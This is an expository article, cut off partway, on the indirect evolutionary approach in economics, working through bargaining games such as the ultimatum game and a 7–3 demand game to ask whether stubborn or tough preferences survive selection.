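# Do stubborn preferences survive selection? The indirect evolutionary approach to bargaining

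## How selection can act on preferences rather than on behaviour

The indirect evolutionary approach is a method in economic theory for working out which preferences would survive in a population whose members act rationally on their preferences, while selection rewards only their material success. Economists usually take preferences as given and ask what people who hold them will do, whereas this approach is used to explain the preferences themselves. In bargaining, the puzzle is why people turn down money when they think an offer unfair, hold out for a share at the risk of ending up with nothing, and go to trouble for revenge that brings them no material return. Someone who behaves like this seems bound to do worse than someone who accepts what is offered, so one would expect the disposition to die out.

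Economists distinguish a player's material payoff from the player's subjective preference. The material payoff, or fitness, is whatever determines success under selection, such as money, food or offspring. The subjective preference is the utility function the player acts on, and it can contain anything, including a taste for fairness or for seeing a rival do badly. A payoff maximiser is a player whose utility function is the material payoff. A player with a stubborn preference refuses settlements that would be materially better than no settlement.

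### Two bargaining games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, the money is divided as proposed. If the responder rejects, both get nothing and the game ends. A payoff-maximising responder accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects one offers the smallest possible unit. People in laboratory experiments play quite differently. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, cite pooled experimental figures in which 43% of proposers offered an equal split and responders rejected more than 52% of offers worth less than a quarter of the sum. The smallest share a responder will accept is called the responder's minimal acceptable offer.

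The other game, which is the running example, has no proposer. Two players share 10, and each demands either 7 or 3 without knowing the other's demand. If both demand 7, their demands exceed 10 and both get nothing. If both demand 3, they split the remaining 4 and get 5 each. In the table of this 7–3 game, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other demands 7 | Other demands 3 |
|---|---|---|
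| Demand 7 | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Demand 3 | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching while the others stay put. One player demanding 7 and the other demanding 3 is such an equilibrium. It is also strict, meaning that whoever switches loses. The player with 7 would drop to 5, and the player with 3 would drop to 0. But strangers who meet at random have no way to settle who gets 7, so the equilibrium that matters for them is the symmetric one, in which both follow the same strategy.

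Neither demand will do on its own. Against someone sure to demand 3, the better demand is 7, and against someone sure to demand 7, it is 3. So payoff maximisers randomise. Let q be the probability that the opponent demands 7. Demanding 7 then earns 7(1 − q) on average, and demanding 3 earns 3q + 5(1 − q). A player will mix the two only if they earn the same:

7(1 − q) = 3q + 5(1 − q), which gives q = 0.4.

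Each payoff maximiser therefore demands 7 with probability 0.4 and earns 4.2 on average. This equilibrium is not strict, because both demands earn 4.2 and a player loses nothing by switching between them. Both players demand 7 in 16% of meetings and lose the whole 10, which is why they average 4.2 rather than the 5 they would get if both always demanded 3.

### Selection on fixed strategies

In ordinary evolutionary game theory, individuals don't choose their strategies. Each carries one for life, and strategies that earn more become more common. Economists call this the direct approach. Its central test dates from Maynard Smith and Price (1973). *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) describes the test as a thought experiment in which a few newcomers with a different strategy enter a population where everybody uses the same one, and the two groups' earnings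 are compared. The incumbents' strategy is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy the newcomers might use, the incumbents earn strictly more than the newcomers as long as the newcomers are rare enough.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, give an equivalent definition with two conditions. First, a newcomer must not earn more against an incumbent than incumbents earn against one another. Second, if the newcomer earns the same, the incumbent must earn more against the newcomer than newcomers earn against one another. If the second condition guarantees only that the incumbent earns at least as much, the strategy is neutrally stable, and newcomers may persist. A strategy that is a strict best reply to itself needs only the first condition, because every newcomer earns less against it.

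In the 7–3 game no strategy meets the first condition, so stability depends on the second. If everybody demands 7 with probability 0.4 and 3 otherwise, any newcomer earns 4.2 against them, the same as they earn against each other. Incumbents earn 1.8 against a newcomer who always demands 7, while two such newcomers earn 0 against each other. Against a newcomer who always demands 3, incumbents earn 5.8, while two such newcomers earn 5 each. The mixture is evolutionarily stable, and it is exactly what payoff maximisers would have chosen. Alger and Weibull point out that an evolutionarily stable strategy is always a symmetric Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, so an observer could not tell the population from one made up of payoff maximisers.

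The test is static and doesn't describe how a population changes over time. To describe that, most models assume payoff-monotonic dynamics, in which a type with a higher average material payoff grows faster than one with a lower payoff. In a 7–3 population where each person always makes the same demand, if 30% demand 7, they earn 4.9 on average and the rest earn 4.4, so the demanding type spreads. If 50% demand 7, they earn 3.5 and the rest earn 4.0, so the demanding type shrinks. The population settles when 40% demand 7.

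### Selection on preferences

In the indirect approach, individuals inherit preferences and choose their behaviour according to them. Huck and Oechssler's simplified ultimatum game illustrates this. The proposer divides a sum of 2 by offering the responder either half or a tiny amount ε and keeping the rest. Some responders care only about what they receive. Others also get utility from rejecting the tiny offer, worth more than ε to them but less than 1.

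First, preferences determine behaviour. A vengeful responder offered ε compares it with the pleasure of refusing, and refuses; offered 1, the same person accepts. Proposers cannot tell which type a responder is, but they know the mix of types and choose their best offer accordingly. If ε is 0.1, a proposer who offers it earns 1.9 if the responder accepts, so in a large population this beats the certain 1 from offering 1 only while more than about 53% of responders accept any offer. Behaviour then determines material payoffs, which exclude the pleasure of refusing, so a responder who rejected 0.1 has earned 0. Finally, the type that earned more makes up a larger part of the next generation, proposers face a new mix, and the process repeats.

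Selection cannot act on a preference that never changes what anybody does. Ao and Wu (2026) give an example in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, which applies the indirect evolutionary approach to people who act through AI agents. Their players face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each does better by defecting. Some players are selfish, and others prefer to cooperate with anyone likely enough to cooperate back. When the second group is small and has no AI to help, its members expect defection and defect too. Both types then earn the same, so selection favours neither.

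Huck and Oechssler found that in small groups, selection on preferences almost always leads to fair offers and selection directly on strategies to unfair ones. For the direct version of their game, they gave each individual a fixed plan for both roles. In a population that offers half and rejects anything less, a newcomer who offers half and accepts everything earns just as much as the others, because nobody makes unfair offers, so such newcomers can accumulate by chance. Once there are enough of them, a newcomer who makes the unfair offer earns more than anyone, and unfair offers spread through the population. Returning to fair offers requires a newcomer who rejects unfair offers and later another who makes fair ones. When selection acts on preferences, the second newcomer isn't needed, because proposers see how many responders will refuse and raise their offers themselves.

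Huck and Oechssler still regard the difference as one of degree. A fixed strategy could in principle contain an instruction for every possible state of the population, but they doubt that evolution could produce so many programmes in a reasonable time. In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt analyse a trust game using a series of models, from pure rational choice to blind evolution, and report qualitatively similar results throughout. The ultimatum game suggests that this agreement may not carry over to bargaining.

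The definition of evolutionary stability has to be restated for preferences, because people with given preferences may have several equilibria open to them. In Alger and Weibull's definition, a preference is evolutionarily stable against another if its holders earn strictly more in every equilibrium the two groups might play, as long as holders of the other preference are rare. A preference is unstable if some other preference does better in at least one equilibrium whenever its holders are rare. Some preferences are neither stable nor unstable.

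### What the models assume

Population size can change which preference selection favours. One person's effect on another noticeably changes the average that selection compares in a small population, but not in a very large one. Suppose that ε is 0.1, that everybody makes the tiny offer, and that each member of a group plays every other member once in each role. Put one vengeful responder in a group of 10. By Huck and Oechssler's formulas, this player averages 0.95 a game and the others about 0.89. Each rejection loses the vengeful player 0.1 and the proposer 1.9, and the vengeful player is the only member who never has to make an offer to a vengeful responder. In a group of 100, the vengeful player still averages 0.95, but the others average 0.99. The averages are equal at a group size of 2/ε, here 20, and the vengeful player does better only in smaller groups.

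Results also depend on the assumed observability of preferences, written p, which is the probability that a player sees the opponent's preferences before acting. In Berninghaus and colleagues' trust game, a first player can keep a safe amount or trust a second player. The second player can then reward the trust, which gives the first player 1 and the second a smaller amount, say 0.4, or exploit it, which gives the first player 0 and the second 1. A second player with a strong conscience rewards trust because exploiting it would feel too bad. Suppose such players are common enough that first players trust anyone whose type they cannot see. A second player with a conscience then always earns 0.4. A second player without one earns 1 if the first player cannot see this and 0 otherwise, which averages 1 − p. Second players with a conscience therefore earn more on average than those without if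 p is above 0.6, and less if it is below.

Early models mostly set p at 1. Huck and Oechssler objected that every responder in the ultimatum game has a reason to appear vengeful, and they set p at 0. For the same reason, *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) treats the ability to conceal or feign a preference as evolving together with the preference.

"Selection" is a deliberately loose term in this literature. Alger and Weibull allow for genes, where success means surviving offspring, and for culture, where it means passing on one's ways to others. Huck and Oechssler have in mind children who take parents or peers as role models. Adults may also copy whoever seems to be doing well. In a market, firms that lose money close, and their managers' aims disappear with them. The models seldom specify any of these channels and simply use material payoff as the measure of success. This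 makes them general, but a result about "fitness" applies to a real population only if the thing measured, often money, is what makes a disposition spread there.

All of these models also assume that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences do. Players reach an equilibrium with their preferences fixed before material payoffs begin to shift the mix of types. Huck and Oechssler, for example, do not claim to model learning during an experiment. They want to explain the preferences people bring to the laboratory, so they rely on first-round behaviour. If preferences changed nearly as fast as behaviour, payoffs earned out of equilibrium would also affect selection, and the equilibrium calculations would be a poor guide.

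### Where the idea came from

Alchian (1950) and Friedman (1953) had already asked whether competition justifies the assumption that firms maximise profit. In 1976 Gary Becker asked a similar question about preferences. Collins (2011) recounts in *Rotten kids and altruism* that Becker suggested selection over time might largely explain the preferences economists take as given, and offered a model in which altruism benefits the altruist. In the model, an egoist could gain $800 by an act that costs an altruist $5,000. The altruist cares about both of them and has been giving the egoist money. After losing $5,000, the altruist would cut those gifts by more than $800, so the egoist does not act and the altruist avoids the loss. Collins notes that the result is narrow. The egoist would go ahead if the two sums were reversed, and if the altruist's gifts were spread over a group of ten, each member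 would stand to lose too little to be deterred.

Hirshleifer (1977), in *Economics from a Biological Viewpoint*, made the general case for asking where tastes come from. Collins, in a post with the same title, describes him as scathing about economists' lack of interest in the question. Rubin and Paul (1979), in *An Evolutionary Model of Taste for Risk*, derived attitudes to risk from selection. Collins (2011) sets out their reasoning in *What is the objective?* A young man whose income is too low to attract a mate gains nothing from a safe job that keeps it there, but a gamble might raise it enough. Once he has a mate, he has more to lose than to gain, so caution serves him better. Selection would then produce men who are reckless when young and careful when older.

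Rubin and Paul's young man is foolish only by the standard of expected wealth. He maximises his payoff in mates, which is what selection rewards in their model. Becker's altruist, by contrast, wants something other than the altruist's own material payoff, and comes out ahead only because somebody else reacts to that. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, built on such reactions. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but others can trust a known blusher. Frank's model derives tastes from their capacity to tie people to actions they will later find unattractive, an advantage that Thomas Schelling had described in 1960 as commitment.

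Güth and Yaari (1992) supplied the formal model on which most later work builds. In their model, a preference for reciprocity survives among players who know each other's preferences. The name "indirect evolutionary approach" came later, and Alger and Weibull credit it to Güth and Kliemt (1998), while *Coevolution of deception and preferences* credits it to Güth (1995).

### Cost and reaction

Alger and Weibull show that if each person's material payoff depends only on their own action, not on how others react, and people perceive their situation correctly, payoff maximisers do better than everyone who behaves differently. A preference that departs from fitness can then lower its holder's payoff but cannot raise it.

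When a player has an opponent, the total effect of a preference on the player's material payoff has two parts. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) separates the direct effect of a social preference, which lowers its holder's payoff, from an indirect effect through the opponent's response, which can raise it. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) relies on the same mechanism, in which a rational player who values the game differently gives opponents a reason to play it differently. The commitment effect is the gain a preference brings by changing what others do once they know of it.

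In the 7–3 game, a player who would rather have nothing than 3 gives up 3 each time the other side holds out for 7. If the others know this and back down, the player gets 7. Positions on stubborn preferences differ on how often the others will know, whether they will back down, and what happens when two such players meet. The underlying question is whether the gains from others' reactions make up for the losses the preference causes its holder.

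## The case that visible stubbornness pays

### Giving up the freedom to concede

Suppose one player in the 7–3 game, Ann, has signed a contract that obliges her to pay a third person 4 if she demands 3. Demanding 3 against an opponent who demands 7 would leave her with −1, which is worse than the 0 she gets from a clash. Against an opponent who demands 3, she would be left with 1 if she demanded 3, but would get 7 if she demanded 7. So she demands 7 whatever the other player, Ben, does. If Ben has read the contract, his best reply is to demand 3, and Ann gets 7 without paying the penalty. If he hasn't read it, the contract gains her nothing.

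This illustrates Schelling's point that a bargainer can profit from losing the freedom to concede, as long as the other side knows. Contracts like Ann's are awkward to arrange, however, and Frank proposed that emotions serve the same purpose. Someone angry enough at being left with 3 will prefer to get nothing, and no third person has to enforce that preference. Güth and Kliemt (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, treat commitment to norms, like emotion, as an influence on choice that selection may have shaped.

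The anger has to be real, because a person who could drop it whenever that was advantageous would threaten nobody. The argument therefore suits an evolutionary model better than a model of choice. Some people are irascible without having chosen to be for the gains it brings, others treat them accordingly, and that treatment affects their material payoffs.

### Revenge that rarely happens

Güth and Yaari's model applies this to bargaining. Noeske (2011) recounts in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs* that the model's reciprocators, who tend to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, end up materially better off than opportunists. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) asked why victims harm those who have harmed them even though the damage is already done. Players in his model move in sequence,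 so a victim can respond, and he shows that newcomers with an incentive to hit back have greater reproductive success.

A simple ultimatum game with made-up numbers illustrates the reasoning. The proposer has 10 to divide and can offer the responder either 5 or 1. As in Huck and Oechssler's game, the responder may get satisfaction from refusing the low offer. The revenge parameter, r, is the size of that satisfaction. An avenger is a responder whose r is above 1, and who therefore refuses an offer of 1.

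A proposer who sees that r is above 1 offers half, because that earns 5 and offering 1 earns 0. If r is below 1, the proposer offers 1 and earns 9. As a responder, an avenger therefore earns 5, while a payoff maximiser earns 1. Both types earn the same as proposers, because the revenge parameter applies only to offers received. Avengers earn 4 more each time they respond, whatever the mix of types, so they spread until they make up the whole population.

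No one in this example refuses an offer. An avenger would lose 1 by refusing a low offer, but proposers who know the avenger would refuse don't make one. Even if proposers misjudged avengers half the time and offered them 1, avengers would still average 2.5 as responders, against 1 for payoff maximisers. An observer who saw only the occasional refusals would think the avenger was throwing money away, and would miss the good offers that the same disposition had brought in. Behaviour in experiments is at least compatible with this. Korth (2009), in *Reciprocity*, puts the usual offer at 30–50% of the sum, well above the offers below 20% that responders reject. Some proposers may offer that much because they like to be fair, rather than because they fear revenge.

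The population of avengers is also no poorer than a population of payoff maximisers, since every meeting still divides the full 10. This depends on the order of moves. An avenger insists on a decent share only as responder, and as proposer can offer other avengers the share they want. In the 7–3 game both players make their demands at the same time, so two stubborn players cannot reach a deal.

### The 7–3 game with visible types

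Someone who would rather have nothing than 3 behaves as Ann did under her contract and always demands 7. This makes them an obstinate type, a player who makes a fixed demand whatever the opponent is like. Suppose that a population contains obstinate types and payoff maximisers, and that everyone can see who is who. A payoff maximiser gives way to an obstinate type, and plays the usual mixture against another payoff maximiser. The average payoffs to the player named in each row are:

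| | Meets an obstinate type | Meets a payoff maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Obstinate type | 0 | 7 |
| Payoff maximiser | 3 | 4.2 |

A single obstinate newcomer gets 7 in almost every meeting, while everyone else averages 4.2. If others could not recognise the newcomer as obstinate, the newcomer would also average 4.2. The difference of 2.8 is the commitment effect, and all of it comes from other people backing down.

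The advantage shrinks as obstinate types become common and start meeting each other. Let s be their share of the population. They earn 7(1 − s) on average, and payoff maximisers earn 3s + 4.2(1 − s). The two are equal when

7 − 7s = 4.2 − 1.2s, which gives s = 2.8/5.8, or about 0.48.

When 10% of the population is obstinate, obstinate types earn 6.3 and payoff maximisers about 4.1, so obstinacy spreads. At 60%, obstinate types earn 2.8 and payoff maximisers about 3.5, so obstinacy declines. Any population containing both types moves to about 48% obstinate.

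Everyone there earns about 3.6, compared with the 4.2 that payoff maximisers earned among themselves. Two obstinate types meet in 23% of encounters and lose the whole 10. Two payoff maximisers meet in 27% of encounters and clash in 16% of those. The remaining encounters, about half, pair an obstinate type with a payoff maximiser and waste nothing, but the payoff maximiser gets only 3. Altogether, about 28% of encounters end with nothing, up from 16% when everyone was a payoff maximiser.

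Stubbornness survives even though the average payoff falls from 4.2 to 3.6, because selection compares people with their contemporaries. In the final population, a payoff maximiser and an obstinate type both earn 3.6, so neither can displace the other. Recognition causes much of the loss. When people had fixed demands and nobody could tell them apart, the population settled at 40% demanding 7, with an average payoff of 4.2. Once others can recognise an obstinate player, they give way, which rewards obstinacy beyond the point where it would stop being profitable for an unrecognised player.

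### Why a small distortion pays in almost every game

One might suspect that these games were picked to give the desired answer. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, answer this with a theorem about nearly all games of a certain broad class. Their players choose actions from a continuous range, such as a price or a level of effort. Player i acts on a subjective preference of the form

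U = Π + B(τ),

where Π is the material payoff, B is a disposition that depends on what both players do, and τ measures how strongly the player has it. At τ = 0 the disposition disappears and i is a payoff maximiser. For instance, B could be τ times the opponent's material payoff, which makes i altruistic if τ is positive and spiteful if it is negative. The players reach a Nash equilibrium of the game as they perceive it, and selection counts only Π.

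Take two payoff maximisers and give player i a very slight disposition. If x is a player's action, i's material payoff changes at the rate

(∂Π/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dτ) + (∂Π/∂xⱼ)(dxⱼ/dτ).

The direct effect, the part with xᵢ, is zero because a payoff maximiser has already chosen the action at the top of the payoff curve, where the curve is flat. The part with xⱼ is the indirect effect. The opponent does not choose xⱼ to benefit i, so i's payoff normally still rises or falls with xⱼ, and the opponent normally adjusts xⱼ when i's action changes. The sum is then not zero, so a small amount of τ, positive in some games and negative in others, leaves i better off.

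In their main example, each player's material payoff is (α − bxⱼ − xᵢ)xᵢ, with b between −1 and 1. One can think of the players as two firms choosing how much to produce, with the bracket as profit per unit. Firms can be over- or underconfident, and a firm of type τ believes that α is larger than it really is by τ. Let α be 19 and b be 0.5. Two firms that judge α correctly each produce 7.6 and earn 57.76. If one overestimates α by 1, it produces 8.13, and its rival cuts back to 7.47. The overproduction on its own would lower the confident firm's profit by 0.28, but the rival's cut raises it by 0.54. If the overestimate is only 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.003 and the gain to 0.05. Because a distortion one tenth the size causes about a hundredth of the loss but a tenth of the gain, some small distortion always raises a firm's profit in this example.

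Heifetz and colleagues prove that, for almost every combination of game and disposition, some degree of the disposition raises the material payoff of a player whose opponent has none. They also prove that, for almost every such combination, a population cannot converge to payoff maximisers alone under any payoff-monotonic dynamics that meet some technical regularity conditions. "Almost every" means that if the payoffs and dispositions vary within a family that is described by finitely many numbers and contains small adjustments of each payoff function, a random draw would hit an exception with probability zero. A second version of the theorem uses the corresponding notion of "almost every" for the space of all sufficiently smooth payoff and disposition functions. In the example with two firms, the exception is b = 0, where neither firm's output affects the other.

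The theorem has conditions that matter for bargaining. Players must perceive each other's preferences correctly, payoffs must be smooth, and equilibrium actions must lie in the interior of the range, because the curve need not be flat at an endpoint. The result extends to any finite number of players, but it is vacuous for games without a pure-strategy equilibrium. It doesn't generally extend to infinitely repeated games or games of incomplete information, because these usually have many equilibria close together, and whether a disposition is advantageous can depend on which equilibrium the players are in.

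The result also doesn't cover pure equilibria in games with finitely many strategies. In the 7–3 game, a player whose distaste for a small share makes 3 feel like 2.9 still gives way to a known demand of 7. The player holds out only if the distortion is large enough to make 3 feel worse than 0. The authors say that such games need a global analysis instead of a marginal one, so the calculation with 48% obstinate types can't rely on the result.

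The theorem rules out the old presumption that competition must leave only payoff maximisers, but it also doesn't favour stubbornness in particular. Near payoff maximisation, if a little altruism raises a player's payoff, a little spite lowers it, and vice versa.

### Where such a population ends up

The same authors, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, needed stronger assumptions to find out which disposition takes over. Their 2006 paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, replaces the static stability test with a model that starts from any distribution containing every type within some range and follows it over time.

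They assume that each pair of types has exactly one pure equilibrium to play, and imagine a "types game" in which players choose their own τ to maximise material payoff. They first delete every type that does worse than some other type against all possible opponents. They then repeat this with the remaining types, counting only those as opponents, until no more can be deleted. If a single type is left, the population converges to it, because types that do worse than another type against every opponent die out, and types that did well only against them then die out too. A single type will be left if a type's material payoff curves downwards in its own τ and this curvature is stronger than the effect of the opponent's type on the best choice of τ.

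In the example with two firms, the surviving type is

τ = b²α / (4 + 2b − b²),

which is positive unless b is zero. With α at 19 and b at 0.5 it equals 1, so eventually every firm overestimates α by 1. Each then produces 8 and earns 56, less than the 57.76 that accurate firms would earn among themselves. A lone firm that judged α correctly would do worse still, at 55.75, because its rival would go on producing aggressively. This is the same trap as in the 7–3 game.

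Overconfidence can also raise everyone's payoff. If b is −0.5, each player's action benefits the other, as when two partners put effort into a joint project. With α at 11, the surviving type is again 1, but now everyone earns 56, while accurate players would earn about 53.8. An overconfident partner works harder, which encourages the other to work harder too.

Heifetz and colleagues give a rule for whether the surviving disposition τ will be positive or negative. Suppose that a higher τ makes a player choose a higher action. If higher actions benefit the other player and prompt that player to choose higher actions too, the surviving τ is positive. Reversing one condition makes it negative, and reversing both leaves it positive. In a bargain over a fixed sum, a higher demand hurts the other side, and the best reply to it is usually a lower demand. Both conditions are reversed, so where its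 assumptions hold, the rule implies a disposition to demand more than a payoff maximiser would.

### Seeing preferences imperfectly

The most vulnerable assumption is that players can fully see each other's preferences, and Heifetz and colleagues offer a partial defence of it. People who meet repeatedly may not need to see each other's preferences at all. Under the conditions that guarantee a unique equilibrium in the dynamic model, players who respond each time to their opponent's last move reach the same equilibrium as players who knew each other's types from the start. A stubborn person's reputation would then form in the first few rounds.

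Heifetz and colleagues rework the two-firm example in three ways for cases where this doesn't help. In one version, players see each other's types in a fraction p of meetings and know only the distribution of types in the rest. With α at 19 and b at 0.5, their formula gives a surviving overestimate of 1 when p is 1, about 0.5 when p is 0.5 and about 0.1 when p is 0.1. The overestimate shrinks roughly in proportion to p and vanishes only when p is zero.

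In another version, players see each other's type with random error. Payoff maximisers again fail to take over the population. The proof assumes that the error has a maximum size, so that players can still distinguish a strong enough disposition from none.

The last version allows for bluffing. Each player sends a signal m of their type τ and loses c(τ − m)² in fitness, so the penalty grows as the signal moves further from the truth. Selection acts on both signals and dispositions. In the numerical example, when c is 1, the population ends up with a true overestimate of 0.80 and an advertised one of 1.00. When c is only 0.1, the advertised overestimate hardly changes, at 1.01, but the true one falls by more than half, to 0.29. If there were no penalty for bluffing, opponents would ignore the signals and the disposition would bring no advantage.

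These results show that the commitment argument can still hold when recognition is imperfect. But they all come from one example, chosen because it has a single equilibrium even when players are unsure of each other's types. Heifetz and colleagues say they cannot extend their theorem to imperfect observation in general, because most games of that kind don't have a single equilibrium.

### Few types, and recognition assumed

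The models described so far let very few preferences compete. Noeske notes that the reciprocity motive in Güth and Yaari's model is restricted, since its players cannot enjoy proposing a fair division. The ultimatum game with offers of 5 and 1 is even more restricted, which is partly why its outcome is fair. Suppose that proposers could offer any amount and see each responder's minimal acceptable offer. A responder who insisted on 5 would get 5, and one who insisted on 9 would get 9. Neither would lose anything as proposer, so selection would push demands up towards the whole 10, well beyond the offers of 30–50% that Korth reports. Visible commitment explains why refusing bad offers can be advantageous, but it does not explain on its own why people stop at roughly half.

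Heifetz and colleagues cover a far larger range of dispositions, but one at a time. Members of each population differ only in the strength of a single disposition, as when some firms are more confident than others. No newcomer can enter with an altogether different preference. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya object that once any preference may enter, payoffs as low as those in the 7–3 population cannot last. Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge the wider complaint that results in this literature tend to rest on preferences tailored to the game being studied, and they offer their theorem as a reply.

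These models mostly assume that players can recognise one another's types. *Combining Rational Choice and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2000), which sets out a general framework for the indirect approach, defines its two-player games with observable types. Güth allows for incomplete information about the incentive to hit back, but studies his other extensions only under complete information. The variants with imperfect observation fix p, the size of the errors and the cost of bluffing in advance, whereas Frank also considered people who must pay to scrutinise one another. Heifetz and colleagues give the same reason as Frank for thinking bluffing costly: the signs of strong emotion, such as tense muscles and rapid breathing, are automatic, and a person who could suppress them at will would also react more slowly to a predator or an enemy.

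## How much toughness survives when people bargain over a surplus

When proposers in the ultimatum game can see what each responder will accept, nothing stops selection from pushing responders' demands towards the whole sum. In most bargaining, however, a tough player sometimes ends up without a deal, because the other side is tough too or there is less to share than the player assumed. Toughness then improves the terms of some bargains and makes others fail, and how much survives depends on which effect is larger. Rasmusen, using a bargaining model without evolution, expects a limit to toughness because whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

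### Fixed demands over a known sum

In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) let obstinate types compete with sophisticated agents, who recognise an opponent's strategy and adapt to it. According to *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004), obstinate types in this model can demand any share of the sum, a sophisticated agent takes whatever an obstinate opponent leaves, and two sophisticated agents split the sum equally.

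Suppose that the sum is 10 and that the population can contain greedy types, who always demand 7, fair types, who always demand 5, and sophisticated agents. The payoffs to the player named in each row are:

| | Meets a greedy type | Meets a fair type | Meets a sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy type | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Fair type | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Sophisticated agent | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Without sophisticated agents, many mixtures of demands can persist. One example is the population from the 7–3 game, where 40% demand 7, the rest demand 3, and everybody averages 4.2. A sophisticated newcomer to that population gets 3 when meeting someone who demands 7 and 7 when meeting someone who demands 3. The newcomer therefore averages 5.4, so sophisticated agents spread.

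If everybody is sophisticated, everybody earns 5, but a greedy newcomer who demands 7 gets it. Greedy types spread until they make up 40% of the population, where both types average 4.2. A newcomer who demands 9 would then average 5.4, because the 60% who are sophisticated still give way. Once 9 has replaced 7 as the greedy demand, the two types earn the same only when 80% are greedy, and everybody then averages 1.8. A newcomer who demands the whole 10 does slightly better than that. Such newcomers eventually drive out the sophisticated agents and then earn nothing from one another.

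Enough fair types can prevent this from starting. In a population of fair types and sophisticated agents, every bargain ends in an equal split. A newcomer who demands 7 gets it from sophisticated agents and nothing from fair types, so the newcomer averages less than 5 if fair types make up more than two sevenths of the population. A newcomer who demands the whole 10 averages less than 5 only if fair types make up more than half. Ellingsen's condition comes from this second threshold. A population is neutrally stable if and only if more than half of its members are fair types and the rest are sophisticated, so an equal split is the only stable outcome.

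Insisting on half gives a fair type no individual advantage. In the table, a sophisticated agent does as well as a fair type against two of the three opponents and better against the greedy one. Fair types keep greedy newcomers out, but everyone benefits equally from that, so selection does not keep the fair types' share of the population above one half. If it drifts lower, greedy types can invade again.

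Dawid and Dermietzel tested how much this matters by simulating 100 agents over 50,000 rounds. Agents occasionally copied one another and were more likely to copy successful agents, but 1% of the time they picked a strategy at random instead. When only fixed demands were available, the agents soon settled on equal splits and kept to them. When they could also be sophisticated, equal splits repeatedly broke down. In one run, many agents had switched from fair to sophisticated by about round 20,000, which changed nothing at first because the two behave alike in such a population. Some 3,000 rounds later, a few agents began demanding everything. Their strategy spread until hardly anyone could reach agreement, and demands stayed well above half for almost 10,000 rounds.

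The agents lost less in this way when they looked more widely before copying. In one set of runs, all agents revised their strategies together every 50 rounds. The average payoff, on a sum of 10, was about 3.0 when each agent copied the best of five randomly chosen agents and 4.6 when each copied the best in the whole population. The second figure was higher because fair types took over again much sooner after a breakdown. These populations spend much of their time at Ellingsen's equal split, but they do not stay there permanently.

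### When the size of the sum is uncertain

Ellingsen also found that in sufficiently noisy environments, sophisticated agents and greedy obstinate types coexist, and some bargains fail. A made-up example shows how this can happen. The sum is 8 or 12 with equal probability, so it still averages 10. Obstinate types choose their demand without knowing the sum, while sophisticated agents see it before they act. Two obstinate types share equally anything that neither has claimed.

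Two fair types who each demand 5 now clash and get nothing when the sum is 8. When it is 12 they get 6 each, so they average 3. A sophisticated newcomer gets what a fair type leaves, either 3 or 7, and averages 5. If fair types demanded only 4, they would avoid these clashes and average 5 with each other, but a sophisticated newcomer would get 4 or 8 against them and average 6. With a known sum, sophisticated agents could enter a fair population only by drift. Here they earn more than fair types, so selection removes the fair types, who had been keeping greedy types out.

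Greedy types who demand 8 can then enter, because sophisticated agents always accept that demand. A sophisticated agent who meets a greedy type gets nothing when the sum is 8 and 4 when it is 12, an average of 2. The population settles when 60% are greedy. Greedy types then earn 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, and sophisticated agents earn 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.2.

Demands do not keep rising from there as they did when the sum was known. Somebody who demands 12 gets it from a sophisticated agent only half the time and so averages 6, which means a demand of 8 earns more on average. A demand of 8 also leaves sophisticated agents something when the sum is large, so they survive. Fair types cannot return, because a newcomer who demands 5 gets nothing from greedy types and averages only 2.

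In the working-paper version, Ellingsen (1995) summed up the mechanism as "flexibility attracts greediness". Two greedy types meet in 36% of encounters and never agree, so the population loses 36% of the surplus it could have shared.

Laboratory subjects usually know exactly how much they are dividing, while people who negotiate over a wage or a house often do not. If subjects bring their dispositions from outside the laboratory, as Huck and Oechssler supposed, the case in which the sum is uncertain may be the better guide to which dispositions selection has produced, even when the sum in the experiment is known.

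### Toughness as a distorted sense of value

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, treat toughness as a matter of degree, unlike the obstinate type, which makes the same demand whatever is at stake. A buyer and a seller bargain over an object, and each knows privately what it is worth to them. During the bargaining, a tough seller comes to feel that the object is worth more to them than it really is, and a tough buyer comes to feel that it is worth less. Heifetz and Segev connect this with experimental findings of the endowment effect, where people tend to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, and the self-serving bias, where people tend to see a dispute in the way that favours their own side.

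Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, work through the model with numbers. Suppose each side's true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $1,000. Each can see how tough the other is, but not what the object is worth to the other. The seller names a price and the buyer simultaneously makes a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the price, they trade at the midpoint of the two. Selection depends on gains measured at true values, so a seller who accepts $600 for an object worth $500 to them has gained $100, even if the sale felt painful.

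Even without toughness, the seller asks for more than the object is worth to them, and the buyer bids less than it is worth to them. In equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer values the object at least $250 more than the seller does. The buyer values it more in half of all meetings, but only about 28% of meetings end in a sale. Each side gains about $70 per meeting on average, counting the meetings without a sale.

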